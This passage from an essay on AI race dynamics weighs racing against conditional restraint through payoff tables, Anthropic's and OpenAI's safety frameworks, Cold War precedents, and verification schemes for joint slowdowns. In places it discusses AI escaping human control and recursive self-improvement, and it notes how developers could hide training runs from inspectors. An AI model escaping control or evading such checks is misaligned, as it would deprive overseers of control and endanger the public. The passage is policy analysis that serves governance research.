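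They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the rival does. This is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better in every case. A country gets 3 points either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. It never does worse by racing, so these numbers don't yet justify holding back.

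They justify this by claiming that each side influences the other. Suppose a country that races is certain to provoke its rival into racing too, and so gets 1 point. A country that holds back gets 3 points if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Holding back is then better on average as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is less than two-thirds. They caution against reading much into the exact numbers, but the result depends on premise 4, because if the rival's choice were fixed in advance, racing would be at least as good as holding back whatever the rival chose.

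They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they saw no real race to artificial general intelligence, because governments were investing fairly little and researchers still moved between countries. That is less reassuring since September 2026, when the Speaker of the House rejected a moratorium for fear of losing America's edge over China. The next section examines how far states have influenced their rivals in the past.

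### Accident or misuse

People who want to race often fear both that AI will escape human control and that a tyrant will use it. The first fear weakens the second as a reason to race, because an AI that nobody controls is no use to a tyrant. The more likely a loss of control is, the less it matters who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI proves easier to control, catastrophic misuse could become more likely, because a controllable AI does what its owner wants.

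The next table keeps v at 0.5 and the chances of finishing first at 70% and 50%. Only the chance of an accident changes.

| Risk if racing, risk if slowing, rival's risk | Race | Slow down alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, 70% | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| 4%, 2%, 6% | 0.813 | 0.725 |

Slowing down is better when accidents are likely and care prevents a good share of them, even though the rival's victory is worth only half as much as one's own, but racing is clearly better when accidents are rare. The argument for racing is therefore most convincing to people who think AI is easy to control and fear its owners. It is least convincing to people who think a catastrophic accident is likely but that care would make it much less likely.

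The comparison also assumes that the careful party would use its victory well. Cowen worried that the government with the strongest AI might become "the bad guy itself". Distrust of one's own government weakens the case for racing because it raises v. If a safe win by one's own side is worth only 0.8 of what one hoped, and the rival's is worth 0.5, then v is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, rather than 0.5.

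### "Someone else will do it"

A developer can use a careless rival to excuse almost any danger. Suppose a company's system has a 60% chance of destroying humanity and its rival's has a 70% chance. If v is 1 and the company has a 70% chance of finishing first, its participation raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 30% to 37%. Participating therefore passes the break-even comparison, and it would still pass if the two risks were 98% and 99%.

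The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. A laboratory offers a job in chemical and biological warfare to George, an unemployed chemist who opposes such weapons. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and push the research further. Williams objected to any theory that says George should obviously accept, because such a theory leaves out the difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent.

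However that dispute is settled, the excuse works only if the rival replaces the careful party. That happens in a race where only the winner's system matters. But if both systems would run side by side, each adds its own danger. In the earlier example of six developers with a 10% risk each, the sixth raised the chance of disaster from 41% to 47%, and the risk from the other five did not excuse that increase.

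The excuse that a rival will build it anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each build only because the other will, each is right about its rival, but if either decided not to build, the other would lose its reason to. Before accepting the excuse, a board should ask for a named rival, and "China" is too vague an answer when the nearest competitor is in San Francisco. The board should also ask when that rival would build the system and what evidence shows that it would not respond to restraint.

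### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has had to decide how far a rival's carelessness justifies relaxing its own precautions. In September 2023, it became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

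The pledge always had an exception based on what rivals did. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also urge the American government to act.

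On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the pledge. Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result that all would prefer. In the current text (2026), the company argues that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

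In terms of the break-even comparison, Anthropic expects a pause to lower its chance of finishing first and to raise its rivals' risk. Both effects are plausible, and the example shows that together they could outweigh a large gain in safety. But Anthropic gives no numbers, so nobody can check whether they would, and it profits from staying in the race.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. Tests could no longer rule out that its models would help somebody make a biological weapon, but they could not show that the danger was high, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Part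 of the risk is therefore irreducible if Anthropic acts alone, but not if it works with a government.

Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then face expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy replaces the pledge with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals do.

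Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the danger "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on that argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit how much danger it can be used to justify.

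### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and some accused Anthropic of breaking it. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. But they point out that the exception made every commitment conditional in principle, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the change a move away from "implied unilateral commitments". Others reply that the commitments were stronger than "implied" suggests.

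The exception is a weak defence for removing the pledge. It applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it didn't need the exception when it removed the pledge. A better defence is that Anthropic always intended the policy to be a "living document", and anyone who read it closely could have known that Anthropic might revise it. Even so, readers could reasonably have expected Anthropic to revise the details and keep the pause.

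Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to abandon its pledge openly than to leave in place a pledge it would not honor. They argue that if Anthropic had relied on the exception instead, it would have been tempted to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not its new reports. Rivals and governments now also have a reason to doubt Anthropic's next promise, which makes joint restraint harder to arrange.

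### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy contains the conditional restraint that replaced the pledge. It covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
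| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it has done so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a careless close rival, the case that advocates of racing have in mind. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, but outsiders cannot hold it to that.

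It also requires clear evidence that nobody is close behind, which Anthropic will rarely have because leads are measured in months and the best models are often secret. In the second row, one careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment for everybody.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in an assurance game. Two companies with the old policy would both hold back until one saw the other racing, much like the firms that pace each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Under the new policy, each could wait for strong evidence that the other had become careful, and neither would strengthen its safeguards.

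The appendix may soon come into force because it depends on the term "highly capable", which refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross it either by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or by helping to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

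The first row of the table could therefore apply as soon as such a model is imminent, if Anthropic also has a clear lead. Investors did not learn which model the company had in mind or when it expected to finish it. The appendix is part of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic's policy page still listed as current on 2 December.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a structure closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may lower them if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

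The last condition prevents companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to one another. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful company. Anthropic's appendix sets no equivalent minimum for competing with careless rivals, apart from the existing protections it has promised to maintain.

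Whether the overall risk would rise depends on the kind of danger. If a rival already gives anyone who asks detailed help with a biological weapon, a would-be attacker can go there, so OpenAI would add little risk by offering the same help. Losing control of an AI is different, because a second poorly controlled system can escape whether or not the first one does. A company that applied the clause honestly could therefore sometimes relax its safeguards against misuse, but hardly ever those that keep its own AI under control.

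## Testing the judgement on states that held back or raced

According to Premise 4, rivals will keep going when one party slows down. Three cases from US history can help test this, because historians now know much of what the rival was doing in each. The United States raced Germany to the atomic bomb in the 1940s, held back from nuclear tests alongside the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1961, and gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else.

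### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Henry Kissinger issued the orders to carry out the decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would give up lethal and incapacitating germ weapons, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. The Director of Central Intelligence would keep monitoring other countries' programmes.

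Nixon's advisers did not assume that the Soviet Union would follow. That October, the National Security Council staff had written that intelligence on the subject was very limited and the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". Their case rested on the weapon's own limits, since its effects were hard to predict or confine and it would probably be redundant in a nuclear war. A country attacked with germs would also take so long to detect the attack and reply in kind that the reply would achieve little. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

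In the break-even comparison, the United States therefore gave up almost no chance of winning anything when it held back, and it kept its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union then behaved much as premise 4 predicts. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), it decided at the end of 1971 to expand its programme massively. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production facilities, plus a large test site. Some of the facilities could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

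The cheating did little direct harm to the United States. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems, sprays and bomblets dropped from aircraft, could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He infers that the targets were in Europe and China. However, Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how smallpox or plague, released over a few North American cities after a nuclear war, might have started a pandemic among the survivors. He calls this capability theoretical, and his account of Soviet war plans draws on conjectures by scientists who had no clearance to see the plans.

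The only people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The main harm to the United States was knowing so little about the programme for so long. Western governments learned its scale only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989, 17 years after the signing.

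Continuing the American programme would probably not have helped. If retaliating with germs was useless in 1969, it would have been useless in 1980 too. Soviet researchers had also been taking ideas from American work. According to Leitenberg, virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

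It seems odd that the Soviet Union spent so much on a weapon the Americans considered nearly useless. Zilinskas explains that some Soviet commanders shared the American view. The programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and they doubted that a growing nuclear power needed it. He thinks Nixon's decision might have strengthened their doubts.

Two men with a stake in the programme prevailed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. He probably thought promising new weapons was the quickest way to get it. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably argued that the Americans had lied and moved their work into companies and universities. Documents from the period remain secret, so Zilinskas infers much of this from interviews and circumstances.

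On this account, American restraint had some influence in Moscow, but people who wanted the programme could dismiss it because nobody could verify it. From 1965, the FBI and the Army even helped them by feeding false information about American germ weapons to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, and they stopped only in 1971.

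For more than a year the United States held back while telling the Soviet Union that it was racing, but historians are unsure how much this deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history, suggested it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since a false report can change what a programme makes without being the reason the programme exists.

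### Racing against a German bomb

The atomic bomb project began with a reasonable fear of a Nazi bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, explains that this fear first led émigré scientists such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein to press for action.

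By the end of 1942, however, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued some research but built nothing on the scale of the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Americans didn't know this, so General Leslie Groves, who ran their project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, and by the spring of 1945 the Allies were certain of it.

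The work went on at full speed. According to CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue, although Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was an exception and left at the end of 1944. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

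So premise 4 was false for more than two years of this race because the Germans had given up for their own reasons. Nobody had held back, so the case provides no evidence that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other. It is better evidence that a project begun to beat a rival can continue after the rival drops out. The American project also created a new competitor sooner than expected. Soviet spies copied the bomb design, and the Soviet Union tested a near-replica in 1949.

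### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea almost at once, but others wanted a proper calculation.

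Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up such a calculation in August 1946, a year after the first bombs, and it probably resembles the wartime reasoning. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, mainly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Their most pessimistic version assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction.

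Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further effect would drain more energy from a larger fireball. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

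The three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world that the scientists are often said to have accepted comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, gave many years later. The 1946 calculation contains no such probability. It found that the reaction could not sustain itself, so the remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake. That risk was not negligible in a new science. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

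This safety work addressed a catastrophe that all sides would have shared, and it greatly reduced the uncertainty. In 1979 a more thorough study ruled out a self-spreading explosion in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, because no known equation gives the point at which a system escapes control.

Compton also addressed the argument for racing, recalling in the same interview that he had thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He therefore considered even Hitler's victory much better than extinction, whereas under full enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the two are equally bad. The scientists did not take the remaining risk to beat Hitler, since Germany had surrendered ten weeks before they tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

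### The missile gap

*Are you really in a race?*, by the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield, describes a second mistaken race alongside the one against a German bomb. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was rapidly building intercontinental missiles and could soon destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought they were again in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

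In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1961 or 1962. But Belfield notes that Soviet leaders decided that year against a large build-up. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the official American estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The United States kept building anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union then began the build-up that the Americans had feared a decade earlier, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. By racing against a Soviet threat that did not yet exist, the United States may well have helped to bring it about, though nobody can say exactly how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American missiles.

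Belfield considers both American projects defensible when they began, but argues that their main consequence was to speed up dangerous developments unilaterally. That seems too strong for the atomic bomb, which also contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much. He advises experts to make sure that the race is real, to be careful when others emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their own influence too easily.

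He chose these two cases as warnings, so they do not show how often people are wrong about a race. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), he and Christian Ruhl accept that not all sprints for new military technologies are mistaken, and they recommend vigorous intelligence-gathering instead of complacency. The Soviet germ programme supports both points. The Americans failed to notice that the Soviets were secretly expanding it. The Soviet leaders, in turn, were racing by mistake if they believed that the American programme had continued.

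The intelligence from Alsos and the satellites cost far less than the weapons programmes whose assumptions it disproved. In both cases, though, it came too late to change the plan, because by then the programmes had other supporters and purposes. A government that races because of a rival could decide beforehand what evidence about that rival would make it stop.

### The test moratorium and the test ban

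The nuclear powers tried conditional restraint in 1958. In March the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests, just after finishing a long series of them. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also refrained. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain rushed through more tests before the deadline. The Soviet Union finished its tests a few days after the deadline, but Eisenhower let the moratorium stand.

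No treaty required any country to stop testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with two days' warning. It had clearly prepared in secret, and it carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but was not ready for a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy told Americans that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

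This is the best historical example for people who accept premise 4. The Soviet Union used the pause to prepare, and the United States let its own preparations lapse. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains. But the United States still had roughly nine times as many nuclear warheads, so it kept its lead despite the delay of about eight months. Restraint had also led to nearly three years in which none of the three powers tested. A party with a narrow lead would have taken a much greater risk by pausing.

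Less than two years later, a different form of restraint succeeded. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

| | Moratorium, 1958–61 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate declarations | Ratified treaty |
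| Tests covered | All | Those in the air, in space and under water |
| Could rivals detect a breach? | Not always, if it was small and underground | Usually, from a distance |
| Notice before leaving | None agreed | Three months |
| Result | The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months | None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since |

The treaty lasted mainly because it banned less. Each side could still develop weapons by testing underground, so neither had much to gain by cheating, and a test in the atmosphere would have been hard to hide. The drawback was that the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. But the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the harm that had most alarmed the public.

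The treaty also survived even though France and China stayed out of it. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three original parties did not resume their atmospheric tests in response. Their arsenals were so much larger that they could ignore the holdouts.

### How AI differs

Germ weapons made no money, but AI companies sell the same models that may become dangerous, and armies, hospitals and laboratories want them too. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is therefore weak evidence about whether a state would give up AI altogether. It is more relevant to particular abilities that are dangerous but not very useful to their owner, such as a public model's ability to help design a virus. The test ban also suggests that states might give up something dangerous that they can do without, because its parties gave up the most harmful way of testing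 and kept a substitute.

AI also advances faster than these governments learned what their rivals were doing. The Allies took about two years to discover that Germany had abandoned its bomb. American intelligence took about three years to correct its mistaken belief in a missile gap, and the Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years. If a lead in AI lasts only months, a race could be over before a government knew whether its rival had been racing. Testing a rival's released models helps, but it reveals little about its unreleased ones.

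In all these cases, governments owned the programmes. Nixon could end one with a memorandum, but an American president who wanted to stop AI development would have to restrain several private companies with investors and customers. Ownership did not guarantee control, since Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish the germ programme Russia had inherited, yet the military officials who had run it stayed in their posts. Private developers may find it harder to keep a secret for 17 years, because their staff often change employers. The developers also have a motive to exaggerate a foreign threat, as Ovchinnikov did when he wanted money for biology.

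The most important difference from AI is that a nuclear weapon or a stock of anthrax mainly threatens other countries if its owner decides to use it. American nuclear weapons could deter that decision, so the United States could tolerate a cheating rival. But deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. If a Soviet laboratory accident could have killed everyone on Earth, American restraint would have left Americans exposed to the whole Soviet risk, just as it would leave them exposed to the risk from a rival's uncontrollable AI.

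But such a danger would also have threatened the Soviet leaders. The Sverdlovsk leak killed dozens of their citizens without endangering their rule, and they continued the programme. A government that believed its own programme could destroy the government itself would have a much stronger reason to stop, whether or not its rival had stopped. We can't tell from the history of these weapons how often governments would act on that reason, because the only danger of this kind that the atomic bomb's builders seriously considered, that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, turned out not to exist.

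## Setting terms on which rivals slow down together

The 1963 nuclear test ban outlasted the moratorium before it because its terms made cheating easier to detect and less worthwhile. AI rivals who want conditional restraint also need to agree on what starts the slowdown, how each party can tell whether the others are complying, how they respond to cheating, and what ends the slowdown.

### The event that starts a slowdown

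Most proposals in 2026 concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. AI could then advance faster than people can check it, so a natural trigger for a joint slowdown would be when AI systems do most of the research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, reports several measures of how close that point is. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it asked Claude what to do next in each case. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

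Any of these measures would make a poor trigger. Lines of code measure quantity more than quality, Anthropic suspects that its staff overestimated their gains, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. A developer near the threshold could also change how it counts. Anthropic's two statements in November about its research threshold suggest that even a company applying its own definition can be unsure whether it has crossed the threshold.

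Uncertainty about where the danger starts can be enough to destroy cooperation, as it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Rivals can still agree on a clear limit of their own. A limit on the amount of computation in a training run is arbitrary, since nobody knows that the danger starts just above it, but exceeding it is a definite act that the others can punish.

The drawback is that a fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods tripled what developers could get from the same computation every year (an invented rate), then after two years a run at the limit would be equivalent to an original run nine times as large. Someone therefore needs the authority to lower the limit. Signs that the limit is failing would include long arguments over whether anyone has reached it and a series of models that all stop just short of it.

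### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. Suppose a developer gains 20 points by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught. Complying is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above 40%. If undetected cheating instead gains 120 points because the winner takes everything, that threshold rises to 80%. The same inspections could therefore sustain an agreement while the prize is small but fail as it grows.

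Anthropic expects AI to be much harder to inspect than older weapons. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and AI chips have many innocent uses. Anyone who secretly continues development during a pause could take the lead.

Large data centres are the easiest part to check. Epoch AI tracks many of the biggest using satellite pictures and building permits. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so their sales records also show roughly who has them, apart from smuggled ones. But satellite pictures don't show whether a data centre is running models for customers or training a dangerous one.

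Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether developers are following agreed rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the recorded run to confirm that it produced those snapshots. If the developer had secretly trained something else, the snapshots wouldn't match its record.

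In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways states could check one another's use of thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

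Six independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a cheat would together have an 88% chance. But a government that controlled the building, the network and the staff might defeat several of them at once, so the true figure could be much lower.

| What a rival wants to know | What helps now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite pictures, permits, chip sales | A full count of smuggled chips and small sites |
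| What are the chips doing? | Company records, evaluators inside the company | Tested devices that reveal the use without revealing secrets |
| Has somebody found a much cheaper way to train? | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Any dependable method |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because a new method can be written down in a notebook. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track the chips, and ban dangerous research by law. They thought this plan would be technically sound if states adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

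When verification fails to catch a violation, the other parties may notice it only through indirect signs. A rival might release a model far better than its declared computing power can explain, or its researchers might stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals.

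### Responding to a breach

The simplest threat is to race forever after a single breach, as the firms do in some of the models described earlier. If the checks make mistakes, this threat can destroy an agreement that nobody broke. If a monthly check wrongly accuses each of two honest developers 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation within two years is 62%, so the agreement would probably collapse.

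A milder response could start with a closer inspection. If that confirmed the breach, the violator could have to pause development for a period equal to the lead it had gained in secret. The aim is to remove the benefit of cheating without restarting the race.

The response also has to come in time. Suppose a secret project needs six months to win a decisive lead. If the others take two months to notice and three to restart their own work, they have a month to spare. The United States needed about eight months to resume its atmospheric nuclear tests, which would be too long here. A party can stay ready by keeping its chips and research teams together, but doing so may lead its rivals to suspect that it is preparing to cheat.

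The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that no government could enforce a pause on another "of sufficient size and power", even if it reliably detected cheating. This is true, and it was also true of the test ban. Nobody could have forced the Soviet Union to keep the treaty, but the other parties could have resumed their own tests. That kind of response can be enough between large states if each prefers joint restraint to a race. If one would rather race, or expects to win before the others can react, the objection is decisive.

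### Ending the slowdown

A slowdown with no rule for ending it frightens people who might otherwise accept it. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised in the same statement to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". A rule that requires developers to eliminate the risk would make the pause permanent, because part of the risk is irreducible. The parties need to name a level of risk they would accept, or a safety result they want to see before they continue.

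A fixed end date is easier to agree on, but it will arrive whether or not anyone has made progress. AI developers could also stockpile chips and ideas during the slowdown, then rush ahead when it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. A gradual restart or a date that the parties could extend would reduce this danger. The rule would have failed if the parties spent the slowdown preparing for its end and produced little new safety research.

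### The June post and the July letter

In its June post, Anthropic names most of these requirements, writing that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose answers. Its loose model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, although it acknowledges that such inspection systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

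Anthropic said that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, it "would expect" to join one, provided that other developers at or near the frontier did too. A Fudan University account of Anthropic's post highlighted this condition and the requirement that laboratories in several countries stop together. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he doubted the post was "a genuine call to slow down". His doubt is hard to test because nobody has built the verification systems that would oblige Anthropic to act.

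On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted companies to be able to slow down, with a neutral party to confirm that all of them had. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were not yet asking any company to do so.

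Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter's text and reports that the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously absent. The letter is more important than the small percentages suggest, since the signatories included chief scientists and founders, but it did not represent whole workforces.

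The letter attracted so many people partly because it left the terms open. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Other signatories wanted the option of an indefinite ban. Leicht complained in November that "no one knows" what pacing means or how it would work. The letter requested tools, so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a finished agreement. But people who agree that tools for slowing down are useful may still disagree about when to use them.

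Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI laboratories as unable to risk slowing down alone. The request for monitoring tools fits an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, because it makes most sense from people who think their employers would keep a verifiable agreement.

### A legal wait before AI improves AI

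Amodei (2026) made the most detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He had rejected earlier calls for a pause because, he argued, researchers in 2023 would have had little to do with the extra time, since the models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Current models give them plenty to study, so "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. In other words, he claims that waiting could now lower x, the reducible risk.

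In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American law. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

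The newest idea is a speed limit that would make a company wait, after training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", before using that model to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

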